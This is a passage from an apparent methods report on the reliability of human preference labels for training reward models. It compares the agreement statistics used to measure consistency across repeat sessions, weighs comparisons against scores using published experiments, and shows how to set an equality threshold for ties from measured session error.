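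Birnbaum's newer experiment shows how repeats can separate such rules from slips. One question offered a choice between a certain $8 and a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8, depending on the color of a marble. Of 220 people, 34 chose the certain $8 both times and 41 chose it once, so it received 25% of all answers. If everyone had preferred the gamble and slipped independently a quarter of the time, only about 14 people would have chosen the certain $8 twice (own calculation). Birnbaum estimates that 18% of people systematically preferred the worse option and that the random error rate was 10%. He could call that preference a mistake because the question had a right answer. Preference comparisons usually don't have one, so a developer who wants to detect repeated mistakes needs to add some pairs in which one answer is plainly worse.

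The conversion also assumes that the error rate is the same for every pair, which is rarely true. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, the experimenters adjusted one choice until participants were almost indifferent between the options, then had them repeat it. Participants chose the same option 70.8% of the time, and the paper notes that reversal rates of up to a third are common in such experiments.

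Mixing clear pairs with near-ties makes the estimated error rate too low. In an extreme case, labelers never err on half the pairs and choose at random on the other half. Overall agreement is 75%, which converts to an error rate of 15%, but the true average is 25%. Milder differences in difficulty have little effect. In the earlier example with 70% easy pairs and 30% close ones, the overall agreement of 92.6% converts to an error rate of 3.8%, while converting each group separately gives an average of 4.1% (own calculation). Converting each group separately is still better, because a single average doesn't show that the error rate is 1% for the easy pairs and 11% for the close ones. The term "error" doesn't apply to exact ties, because labelers have no lasting preference.

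A change of mind has the opposite effect, because the conversion treats it as error and so overstates e. True-and-error models were designed for repeats within one short session, during which the researcher can reasonably assume that preferences stay the same. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) gives a reason not to extend that assumption to separate sessions. It reports that some people reversed all 20 of their choices between one block of questions and another. If the errors were independent, even someone choosing at random would do this less than once in a million attempts (own calculation), so these people more likely changed how they decided.

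A researcher can estimate both labeling errors and changes in lasting preferences by showing some pairs twice within each session as well as across sessions. Suppose the labels match 80% of the time within a session and 68% of the time between sessions. The 80% agreement implies an error rate of 11%. If a share q of lasting preferences reversed between sessions, agreement between sessions would be 0.80(1 − q) + 0.20q, which equals 68% when q is 20% (own calculation). Without the repeats within a session, the researcher would have estimated the error rate at 20%. If labelers remember their answers within a session, the 80% is too high, and so is the estimate of q.

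The table makes it easy to test the assumption that lasting preferences and error rates stay the same between sessions. If they do, changes from A to B should be about as frequent as changes from B to A. The 200 pairs pass this test, with 12 changes from A to B and 10 from B to A. In Birnbaum's 2023 paper, a hypothetical table with 5 changes in one direction and 20 in the other, out of 100, clearly fails. The test works only if A always stands for the same kind of answer, such as the newer model's. If the researcher assigned the letters at random, a shift in favor of longer answers or the newer model would add equally to both counts, and the test would not detect it.

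Passing this test doesn't prove that the error rate is right. People who prefer A may err less often than people who prefer B, and Birnbaum shows that two answers per person can't separate the two rates. In his example of 100 people, error rates of 3% and 35% fit the counts perfectly, and so do rates of 10% and 16%. The single figure of 11.3% depends on assuming that both groups err equally often.

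### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa treats a change from A to "equal" as seriously as a change from A to B. For cardinal labels this would be absurd, because a score that moves from 70 to 71 would count as a complete disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of each change into account:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For scores, disagreement is usually the average squared difference between the two labels of an item. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between two labels drawn at random from the pooled labels of both sessions. An alpha of 1 means that every item got the same label in both sessions, and 0 means that two labels of the same item are, on average, no closer than two labels drawn from the pool.

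Alpha for the 200-pair table depends on the definition of disagreement. If A is 1, "equal" is 0 and B is −1, a change to or from "equal" has a squared difference of 1 and a reversal has one of 4. Observed disagreement is (64 × 1 + 22 × 4) / 200 = 0.76, expected disagreement is 1.44, and alpha is 0.47. If every change counts as 1, alpha falls to 0.35, about the same as kappa. An alpha is hard to interpret unless the researcher says how she measured disagreement.

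Researchers use Krippendorff's alpha for agreement both within and between people, so anyone reporting it also needs to say whose labels they compared. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) sets out Krippendorff's distinction between stability (one person over time), reproducibility (different people) and accuracy (deviation from a known standard). Comparing one person's labels from two sessions measures only stability.

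Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, calculated alpha both between people and within each person for ratings of machine translations on a five-point scale. They then standardized the ratings by subtracting each person's mean and dividing by that person's standard deviation. Agreement between people rose from 0.23 to 0.28, because some had been using higher or lower parts of the scale than others. Within-person agreement stayed at 0.40, because the adjustment was the same for all of a person's ratings. Standardizing each session separately would be a mistake in a reliability check, because it would hide any shift in a person's standards between sessions.

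### Correlation and the intraclass correlation

Suppose a labeler scores five answers 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 in the first session, then 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 in the second. Every score has risen by 20 points, yet the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the sessions is 1, because it measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. The correlation would also be 1 if the second scores were 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, which halves the gaps between answers.

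The intraclass correlation addresses this by comparing the variation between items with the variation between repeated scores of the same item. Two versions are relevant here:

consistency = V_d / (V_d + V_e)

absolute agreement = V_d / (V_d + V_s + V_e)

V_d is the variance of the lasting scores or differences across items, V_e is the variance of the session error for individual items, and V_s is the variance due to a shift that affects every score in a session. In the example with the 20-point rise, V_d is 250, V_s is 200 and V_e is zero. Consistency is therefore 1, but absolute agreement is 250 / 450 = 0.56 (own calculation). The shift also lowers alpha with squared differences, to 0.40.

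Researchers disagree about which version to use for a retest. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* recommends absolute agreement in every case, arguing that a retest is meaningless if the repeated measurements don't agree. *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* reports both but relies mainly on consistency, because participants may improve with practice while keeping their relative ranking. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating all the versions and comparing them. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the scores have shifted between sessions. This approach is the most useful for preference labels because it needs no extra data and can reveal a shift that neither figure would show alone.

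Whether a shift matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. If a labeler scores both answers of a pair in the same session, a rise of 20 points for each leaves the difference between them unchanged. But if she scores one answer on Monday and the other on Thursday, the shift can create a preference she never had. When the label is a strength of preference between A and B, a shift moves some pairs across zero or across the equality threshold, so absolute agreement is the safer choice. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes a similar distinction for face ratings, where consistency is enough for ranking faces but selecting those above a fixed score requires absolute agreement.

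The retest correlation (ρ) is the ordinary correlation between the strengths that one labeler gives the same pairs in two sessions. If session errors are independent and equally large in both sessions, it estimates the same quantity as the consistency version, V_d / (V_d + V_e). Researchers should calculate it for each labeler separately and then average the results. Pooling the scores of generous and strict labelers adds the lasting difference between them to V_d, so the correlation can be high even if no individual consistently distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

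The choice of pairs also affects these measures. If the session error has a variance of 1, ρ is 0.8 for pairs whose lasting differences have a variance of 4, and 0.5 for pairs whose lasting differences have a variance of 1 (own calculation), even though the labelers are equally inconsistent in both cases. Some researchers call values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.9 excellent, but these cut-offs don't account for how varied the pairs are. It helps to report the typical size of a change in scale points alongside the coefficient.

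Incomplete reporting is common even in medicine, where retests are routine. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* reviewed questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care and found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores used a correlation but not an intraclass correlation. None of the other 11 stated which version of the intraclass correlation they had used.

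### Comparing published figures

The agreement figures from the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues and the hate speech study are not directly comparable. In the kidney study, participants chose their own usual winner about 86% of the time on the controversial pairs. This figure compares each answer with the person's usual choice, so it corresponds to 1 − e, while the hate speech study's 74.5% compares two answers with each other. Converted to a match between two answers, the kidney figure is 76% for a labeler at exactly 86%, and about 80% on average across participants, so most of its apparent advantage disappears.

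The table below shows what several published figures count, with the same measure applied to the 200 invented pairs.

| Source | Published figure | What it counts | In the 200-pair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 74.2% | Identical labels | 57% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68.0% | Same winner, among pairs decided in session one | 61.6% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | about 86% | Answers that match the person's usual choice | about 89%, estimated as 1 − e |
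| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | 100% | Ratings at most one point apart | 89% |
| Shvets | 0.17 to 0.29 | Cohen's kappa | 0.35 |

Excluding kappa, the values in the last column range from 57% to 89% for the same set of labels. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the nine counts, from which a reader can calculate every rate for ordinal labels in this section. For cardinal labels, they can instead publish both scores for each item and an anonymous code for the labeler.

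## Comparing the stability of ordinal and cardinal labels

Many researchers expect people to answer more consistently when they compare items than when they score them. In *Comparisons Instead of Ratings*, Jones, Brun and Boyer (2011) proposed that users of personalization systems express preferences through comparisons, because several studies had found problems with ratings on multi-point scales. Developers of language models also mostly collect comparisons. According to Whitfill and Slocum, earlier alignment researchers avoided cardinal feedback because they worried it would be noisy, poorly calibrated and mentally taxing.

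The expectation may well be right, but there is little direct evidence for it. In the one experiment discussed here in which people repeated both kinds of label, comparisons were more stable, but chance could explain the difference.

### More steps, more ways to differ

Suppose a labeler judges many pairs in two sessions, and the strengths of preference she feels have a retest correlation (ρ) of 0.8. The table compares several ways a form could record those strengths, assuming that they are normally distributed and that she uses each option equally often on the two-option and five-step forms (own calculation).

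| Form | Identity rate | Expected by chance | Alpha (squared differences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, A or B | 80% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Five steps | 47% | 20% | 0.75 |
| 100 points, standard deviation of 20 | 3% | 1% | 0.80 |

The labeler is equally inconsistent in every row. Her identity rate falls from 80% to 3% only because a finer scale registers smaller changes. Kappa is also biased against finer scales, dropping from 0.59 on the two-option form to 0.33 on the five-step form. Alpha has the opposite bias and is lowest on the two-option form, where a tiny change near zero counts as a complete disagreement.

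A score also describes one answer, while a comparison describes two. Let a score be s = p + a + e, where p is the part that both answers to a prompt share (perhaps the labeler enjoys the topic), a is the part specific to one answer, and e is the session error. If these parts are independent, with variances V_p, V_a and V_e, the retest correlations are

scores: (V_p + V_a) / (V_p + V_a + V_e)

differences between two answers to one prompt: V_a / (V_a + V_e)

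With equal variances, the scores have a retest correlation of 0.67 and the differences 0.50 (own calculation). A labeler can therefore score answers consistently but still change their mind about which of two answers is better. The opposite is also possible, because a passing mood can raise or lower both scores equally. If such moods account for half of the error variance, that half cancels too, and the correlation for the differences rises to 0.67. A reward model that has to rank answers to the same prompt depends on the differences, so a fair comparison of formats should also use them.

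### Repeating both formats

Kreutzer and colleagues wanted to know why an earlier attempt to improve a translation system had produced disappointing results. The system had learned from 148,000 star ratings that users gave to translated product titles, and the researchers suspected the ratings were unreliable.

The new experiment used 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Two systems produced the translations, and the pairs were chosen to differ greatly in estimated quality but little in length. Fourteen people compared the translations in each pair and could answer "no preference". Sixteen people scored the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 for "very bad" to 5 for "very good". All were university students with fluent or native German and English, and none of them saw a reference translation.

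One hundred of the pairs, chosen at random, appeared twice in the comparison task, and their 200 translations appeared twice in the scoring task. The researchers split each task into five sections and never repeated an item within a section. This rules out an immediate repeat but doesn't guarantee a gap of several days.

Self-agreement, measured by alpha, averaged 0.51 for comparisons and 0.40 for scores. The standard deviation across people was about 0.2 within each format, and the difference between formats was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.04 to 0.26 (own calculation), so scores could be slightly more stable or comparisons much more stable. An experiment with separate groups would need about 55 people per format for an 80% chance of detecting the observed difference of 0.11 (own calculation).

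The researchers suggest that a second translation gives people more cues for a consistent judgment. Participants found comparing translations slightly easier than scoring them, with ratings of 5.7 and 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Those who scored struggled to weigh different types of error and to rate long sentences with a few essential mistakes, while those who compared had trouble when the translations were similar or equally bad.

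Two features of the experiment make the size of the difference hard to interpret. Coarser labels tend to have a lower alpha, which puts comparisons at a disadvantage. But the researchers also chose pairs with large differences in quality, which made them unusually easy to compare. A developer whose labelers mostly see closely matched answers can't assume that comparisons will have the same advantage.

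Agreement between raters was nearly the same for both label types, at 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for scores, despite the difference in self-agreement. To test whether inconsistent raters were lowering these figures, Kreutzer and colleagues removed raters whose self-agreement fell below a cut-off. For scores, a cut-off of 0.49 left 8 of the 16 raters, and agreement between them rose to 0.51 (after an adjustment for how each person used the scale). For comparisons, a cut-off of 0.66 left 5 of the 14, and agreement rose to 0.39.

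The cut-offs differed, so this doesn't show that scores benefit more from filtering. The remaining raters' self-agreement also rose, to 0.55 for scores and 0.73 for comparisons, but part of that rise comes from the selection, because some raters pass a cut-off by luck and would do worse on a fresh set of repeats.

The researchers also dropped the items that divided people most, keeping at least 70% of all items. Agreement between people was then 0.32 for scores and 0.35 for comparisons. At mild cut-offs, ambiguous pairs therefore seem to account for more of the disagreement in comparisons than inconsistent raters do.

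### Putting scores on a common scale

Kreutzer and colleagues standardized the scores with each person's mean and standard deviation, which raised agreement between people and left self-agreement unchanged. If a strict labeler gives three answers 1, 2 and 3, and a generous one gives the same answers 3, 4 and 5, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. This increase was the only statistically significant difference in agreement between people among raw scores, standardized scores and comparisons, so correcting for how each person used the scale affected that agreement more than the choice of format did.

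Comparisons have no equivalent correction, but they need it less because a labeler's general strictness affects both answers and cancels out. Other personal habits remain, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that these lower agreement on comparisons.

Standardizing is safe when all labelers score the same or similar items, as they did in this experiment. If one labeler receives better answers than another, subtracting her mean removes a real difference in quality. Each labeler also needs to have scored enough items. With only ten independent scores, the standard error of her mean is about a third of her standard deviation (own calculation), so the adjustment adds noise.

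A developer normalizing strengths of preference between two answers should divide them by each labeler's standard deviation but not subtract the labeler's mean. Suppose a labeler prefers A in three pairs, with strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting her mean gives −1, 0 and 1, which turns one preference for A into a preference for B and another into a tie. Whitfill and Slocum only divide by the standard deviation, which keeps zero as the point of no preference.

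### Turning scores into comparisons

Most studies of ordinal and cardinal labels have no repeat session. Instead, researchers convert scores into comparisons, with the higher-scored answer as the winner, and check these against direct comparisons. This measures accuracy or agreement with other people, so it provides only indirect evidence about stability.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, ran seven such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to score items or to compare them. Five tasks had correct answers, such as the ages of people in photographs. The other two tasks, on advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so "error" there means the share of answers on which workers disagreed with each other. A tie between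 two scores counted as half an error.

| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted scores | Predicted error, converted scores (own calculation) | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 14% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 21% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 25% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 43% | 316 s | 525 s |
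| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 28% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | – | 251 s | 342 s |
| Search results | 31% | 35% | – | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had the lower error in six of the seven tasks. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't compare two items by scoring each in their heads and subtracting. If they did, the two columns of errors should be about the same.

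The predicted column shows the values expected under a simple alternative, in which a direct comparison contains as much random error as one score. A converted comparison contains the errors of two scores, so its typical error is √2 times as large. The prediction treats all pairs in a task as equally far apart and ignores ties. It is too high for three tasks and too low for two, but never by more than five points. The converted labels could therefore be worse even if people are just as careful when they score. In that case, scoring each answer twice and averaging would make the two formats equally stable, but it would take considerably more time.

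Workers took between 36% and 126% longer to complete the scoring tasks than the comparison tasks (own calculation from the medians). These times cover a whole task, so they don't show how much faster a single comparison is than a single score.

Scores did slightly better on the tagline task, which is the closest to preference labeling, but a gap of two points means little with about 50 workers per format. The gap was also reversed in the earlier version of the study. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reported errors of 29% for comparisons and 31% for scores. At most, these figures support the conclusion that neither format has a clear advantage for judging taglines.

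Shah and colleagues also worked out how the choice of format should depend on the size of the dataset. If labelers give n scores, spread evenly over d items, the average squared error of each item's estimated quality is

σ_c² × d / n,

where σ_c is the typical error of one score. With n comparisons spread evenly over all possible pairs, the error follows the same formula, with the typical error of a comparison in place of σ_c and an additional factor. That factor depends on the error and on how widely the items differ in quality, but not on n or d. A format that is better for a large collection of items is therefore also better for a small one, provided that there are enough labels for the formula to apply.

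They tested this on three tasks by estimating the items' true values from the answers of five random workers per format. Comparisons gave a better ranking in all three. Comparisons also gave better estimates of the actual values for distances and piano notes, but the two formats were practically equal for spelling mistakes, where the raw error rates had also been close.

They advise developers to measure the error of both ordinal and cardinal labels on a small sample with known answers before choosing between them. Preference labels rarely have known answers, but collecting labels for the same items again can measure the part of the error that changes between sessions.

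A later paper, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), introduced a statistical test that makes almost no assumptions about how people choose. The test detected a significant difference between direct comparisons and converted scores. More noise in the scores would be enough to cause this difference, because noise moves each item's chance of winning toward 50%. The result therefore doesn't establish that people use different criteria in the two formats.

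### The same people in both formats

Experiments with separate groups can't show whether one person would choose the same winner in both formats. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer science course use both formats on the same language model responses. The participants scored each response from 1 to 5. At a different time and in a new order, they chose between the two responses to each of 40 prompts or stated no preference. Two people labeled each of the 720 pairs.

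Two people gave the same outcome (A, B or no preference) for 59% of pairs when they compared directly and 54% when the researchers derived the outcome from their scores. They named opposite winners for 19% of pairs in direct comparisons and 14% with scores. The remaining pairs, in which one person had a tie and the other a winner, were more common with scores. A weighted kappa, which treats opposite winners as a larger disagreement than a tie and a winner, was almost the same for comparisons (0.40) and scores (0.38). Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous than scores. Their task resembles training a reward model much more than estimating the area of a circle does.

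The researchers found that each person's scores and comparisons gave the same outcome for 60% of pairs and opposite winners for 12%. Strength of preference correlated at 0.55 between the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that the formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing.

That inference needs a repeat within each format. If session errors are independent, they lower the correlation between the formats:

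observed correlation = correlation of lasting preferences × √(ρ_scores × ρ_comparisons)

Here ρ_scores is the retest correlation of the differences between scores. If both retest correlations were 0.55, session error would explain the entire shortfall, and the lasting preferences would correlate perfectly. If both were 0.90, the lasting preferences would correlate at only 0.61 (own calculation), and the formats would be measuring somewhat different things. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because nobody repeated the same format.

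### Do crowd scores predict crowd comparisons?

Averaging over many people removes much of the individual error. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers judged short arguments on debate topics such as flu vaccination. In one task, they said whether they would recommend an argument to a friend preparing a speech, and the share of "yes" answers became its score. In the other, they chose which of two arguments most people would prefer.

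The argument with the higher score won the direct comparison in 75% of pairs, and in 84.3% of pairs with scores more than 0.5 apart. The researchers had selected pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2, so the rate would probably be lower for random pairs, some of which would have closer scores.

Part of the mismatch comes from the limited number of judgments. After quality checks, each argument had about 11 valid answers on average, so the difference between two middling scores has a standard error of about 0.21 (own calculation). A gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. But about 16% of pairs with a gap above 0.5 also had the opposite winner, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. These disagreements may arise because the questions differ. Someone could decline to recommend an argument as it stands because of a clumsy phrase, but still expect most people to prefer it to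 the alternative.

Toledo and colleagues also had the crowd relabel 500 pairs a few months later. The share of people choosing a given argument correlated at 0.81 between the two rounds. For scores, they instead split the existing answers into two halves, which correlated at 0.53. The comparisons had the advantage of more answers, with an average of about 16 per pair, while each half of the scores could have as few as 7. With 16 answers instead of 7, the correlation for the scores would rise to about 0.72 (own calculation with the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the effect of adding answers). The 500 pairs also came from a set in which at least 70% of people had agreed on the winner, which further favors the comparisons. Neither correlation measures whether an individual gives the same label twice.

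### Asking for an amount as well as a winner

These studies all change both whether the labeler judges one response or two and whether she records an amount or only which response is better. Whitfill and Slocum change only what the labeler records, because their labelers see both responses before stating how much they would hypothetically pay for the better one.

The five labelers informally estimated that stating an amount took 6% to 10% longer per pair than only choosing a winner. Workers in the experiments by Shah and colleagues needed far more extra time for scoring.

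Whitfill and Slocum don't report having the same person label a pair twice, so the session error in the amounts is unknown. Only one person labeled each pair in the training data. On a small separate set that several people labeled, agreement was about 67%. The labelers also received bonuses for agreeing with each other, which gave them a reason to guess what others would say.

The researchers tested whether the amounts contain more than noise by training one model on the amounts and another on the winners alone, then having both predict the amounts for new pairs. The model trained on amounts had a 55.92% lower squared error. This is good evidence that the amounts follow some pattern, because noise would be unpredictable. But the test favors the model that had seen amounts in training, and a predictable pattern can also come from a habit such as paying more for longer answers. The figure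 can't be converted into a retest correlation.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence about consistency. Labelers judged responses to three prompts, then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. Training on the amounts favored the model that the labeler preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on winners alone. If session error had dominated the amounts, they probably would not have helped predict the same person's second judgment. The result would be weaker evidence of consistency if a passing mood had influenced both judgments.

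A cardinal label for a pair records which answer is preferred and by how much. If the amounts are unstable, the developer can discard them and keep the preferred answers, provided that asking for an amount doesn't change which answer people choose.

### Does the steadier format train a better model?

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. The first learned to predict a translation's average standardized score. The second used the Bradley-Terry formula to learn from the share of people who preferred each translation. The researchers then tested how well the models ranked 1,314 new translations by the amount of editing needed to match a human reference.

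The rank correlation with this measure (counting less editing as better) was 0.22 for the model trained on scores and 0.13 for the model trained on comparisons. Comparisons therefore produced the worse reward model, despite their higher average self-agreement. Both correlations are low, and the researchers suspect that the models overfitted the small training set.

They see their results as evidence that reliable feedback leads to better reward models, but one of their control experiments casts doubt on reliability as the explanation for the difference between formats. When they replaced the human labels with ones calculated from reference translations, the correlations were 0.26 for scores and 0.13 for comparisons. Human inconsistency can't explain that gap, because no human gave the labels. The scores covered 800 separate items and the comparisons only 400 pairs, and a score also carries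 information about how good a translation is. The calculated comparisons were also weak because the formula assigned a target probability of only 57% (own calculation) to a translation that was better by 0.3 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers then used the reward models to train the translation system. They measured the result in BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a human reference from 0 to 100. The system started at 27.0 and reached 28.1 with the reward model trained on scores and 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Training directly on the 800 human scores, without a reward model, gave 27.5.

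Removing the inconsistent raters hardly helped. The correlation for the score-based reward model rose from 0.22 to 0.23, and the translation system's score stayed at 28.1. For comparisons, the correlation fell very slightly. Agreement among the raters who gave scores had nearly doubled, but the reward model already used an average over all 16 of them, which removes much of the individual error. A dataset with one label per pair has no labels to average, so the result may not carry over to it.

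Whitfill and Slocum report a similar benefit from amounts with modern language models. On new pairs, models trained on amounts identified the preferred response about as often as models trained on winners alone (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with larger amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so the amounts mainly helped the model get important pairs right. In a simulation, training on amounts for 2,000 steps beat training on winners for 14,000. They conclude that amounts would be worth collecting even if they yielded a tenth as many labels. But the simulated amounts had no session error, so the advantage with human labels could be much smaller.

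### Choosing a format

A direct comparison is probably more stable than two separate scores for deciding which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The main evidence is the crowd experiments, in which direct comparisons were usually more accurate and always quicker. The only retest also favored direct comparisons but was too small to confirm the advantage. For subjective judgments of AI responses, the advantage may be close to zero, since Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost equal agreement in both formats.

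Scores or strengths of preference are the better choice when a developer needs to know how much better one answer is than another. Asking labelers to compare two answers and say how strongly they prefer one seems the most sensible default, because it keeps the direct comparison and adds little time. The strengths need their own repeat session before a developer relies on them, because nobody has yet shown that labelers would give similar strengths a week later.

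A developer who wants to know which format gives more stable labels for her own task should have the same labelers use both formats in both sessions, with half of them starting with scores. If labelers' self-agreement in the two formats has a correlation of 0.5, about 28 people would be enough to detect the difference that Kreutzer and colleagues observed, compared with 110 if each labeler used only one format (own calculation).

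To compare the two formats, a researcher should subtract the two scores in each pair, collect preference strengths in the comparison format, and calculate the same retest correlation for both. Comparing directional agreement also requires the two formats to have the same share of ties. If scoring leaves 30% of pairs tied and comparing leaves 10%, the scores will look steadier because more of the difficult pairs have dropped out. Treating the weakest direct preferences as ties until the shares match removes most of that advantage.

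## Setting the equality threshold

Treating weak preferences as ties requires a cut-off. On a slider from −100 (B much better) to 100 (A much better), a strength of 3 is probably a tie and a strength of 80 probably isn't, but the slider doesn't mark where ties end. Repeat data help to place the cut-off because they show how much judgments of the same pair vary.

### Where "equal" labels come from

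The simplest way to get an "equal" label is to give the labeler a button for it. She then applies her own unstated threshold. She may press the button because she sees no difference worth reporting, as the developer assumes, or because she is unsure which answer is better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) defines the middle of its preference scale to include both answers that seem about equal and answers the labeler is unsure about. A labeler who can't follow two long proofs would therefore give the same label as one who has checked both and found them equally good, although only the second labeler's judgment is a reason to give the proofs equal scores.

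A separate "can't judge" button mostly stops labelers from using "equal" to skip hard pairs. In data collected without one, very fast ties, or ties on pairs where other labelers agree on a winner, suggest that labelers were skipping.

Other forms discourage ties. For *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers compared animations of a robot by pressing the left or right arrow key, and the researchers asked them to avoid ties so that every comparison produced a decision. That is understandable with a budget of 400 comparisons, but the lack of ties doesn't mean that few pairs were close. The screen also showed each animation's total reward as a rough guide, so volunteers could have settled close pairs by comparing the totals. Their choices would then be repeatable even if they saw no difference between the animations.

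An analyst can instead collect strengths or scores and label a pair equal when the difference falls inside a band. She can see the threshold and change it later. This approach assumes that zero means no preference and that larger numbers mean larger differences. The simulated preferences in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) violate the second assumption. They run from 0 to 1, and their strength depends on the winner's reward rather than the difference between the two rewards. Two robot movements with rewards of 0.90 and 0.89 (after rescaling) get a preference of 0.95, while movements with rewards of 0.10 and 0 get 0.55 (own calculation). A band around the midpoint of 0.5 would label the two bad movements equal and miss the near-tie between the good ones. The paper uses a band of zero width, so only identical rewards count as equal.

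Some researchers fix the number of ties instead of the width of the band. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses 32 model-generated translations of each sentence and treats the two with the closest automatic quality scores as tied. Because 32 translations form 496 possible pairs, the closest two are almost certain to be similar. The paper also treats the closest pair of summaries for each prompt as tied, but if a prompt has only a few pairs, even the closest summaries may be far apart.

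A statistical model can also estimate the threshold from labels that include ties. The estimate reflects how readily people answered "equal" on that form, so it rises when people use "equal" to skip a comparison and falls when they feel pressure to choose a winner.

### The band and the allowance between sessions

A judgment counts as a tie if it falls within the equality band, and otherwise as a preference for one option. The allowance between sessions is how far two judgments of the same item can differ and still count as consistent. The two are easy to confuse because both are widths on the same scale.

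Ghafouri and colleagues allow for some change between judgments, calling two scores from the same person inconsistent only if they differ by 15 or more points on a scale up to 100. Suppose a labeler compares answers A and B, with positive scores favoring A, and gives +6 on Monday and −6 on Thursday. The change of 12 is within an allowance of 15, but without an equality band her preferred answer has reversed. If she gives +45 and then +90, the change is far outside the allowance, but she preferred A both times.

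The researchers chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores, and they treat a change that large as more than ordinary noise. But if the changes follow a normal distribution, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation even when no lasting preference has changed (own calculation). The researchers counted 20% of comparisons in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms as inconsistent, mostly between similar rather than identical prompts. Those shares alone don't show whether the inconsistency comes from ordinary session error or from an absence of preferences.

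### From session error to a band

In the model x₁ = d + e₁ and x₂ = d + e₂, subtracting one session's strength from the other's removes the lasting difference d and leaves only e₁ − e₂. If the two errors are independent and equally large, their difference has twice the variance of a single error. Therefore

session error = standard deviation of the changes / √2.

Suppose the changes in ratings between sessions, on a slider from −100 to 100, have a standard deviation of 28. The standard error of a rating from one session is then 28/√2, or about 20. An equality band of ±20 counts ratings within one standard error of zero as equal, and a band of ±39 does the same for ratings within 1.96 standard errors (own calculation).

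A labeler with no lasting preference still names a winner 32% of the time with the narrower band and 5% of the time with the wider one. The 5% applies only to exact ties, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the remaining winners are right. The wider band's multiplier of 1.96 comes from significance testing, and nothing about reward models makes it correct. A wider band also discards more real preferences.

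The 28-point figure describes the difference between two judgments, so it is the right starting point for an allowance between sessions, but using it as the session error would be a mistake. With these numbers, 32% of repeated strengths would differ by more than 28 points and 5% by more than 55 (own calculation).

A band for differences between scores needs its own estimate. The analyst should subtract the scores within each session and measure how much the difference changes between sessions. A band from direct comparisons will often be too narrow because converted scores contain extra noise, as Shah and colleagues found.

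Session error matters most near zero, where the band applies. Strengths near the ends of the slider have less room to move in one direction, so including them can distort the estimate. The analyst can restrict the calculation to pairs whose average strength over both sessions is close to zero. Selecting pairs by their first-session strength alone would be worse, because it favors pairs whose error in that session moved them toward zero.

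A few very large changes can also greatly inflate the standard deviation. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 281 cases in which one person had rated the harmfulness of two differently worded versions of the same request. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. If the differences were normally distributed with the same share within 15 points, only about 4% would exceed 30 points (own calculation). The different wording may explain some of the large gaps, but repeat sessions could easily produce a similar pattern if labelers occasionally misread an answer.

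For example, if 90% of changes have a standard deviation of 15 and the other 10% have one of 76, the overall standard deviation is 28. The formula then gives a session error of 20, although the error is only about 11 for most judgments. A safer estimate is 1.05 times the median absolute change, which nearly matches the formula when errors are normally distributed and gives about 12 in this example (own calculation). The occasional large changes still need attention, but widening the band for every pair is a poor way to deal with misreading.

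### One band or several

A single band for all labelers is easy to explain and lets the analyst pool all the repeats. It works less well if labelers differ in how they use the scale or in how consistent they are. If one labeler has a session error of 10 and another has one of 30, then with a common band of ±20 the first names a winner on 5% of exact ties and the second on about 50% (own calculation).

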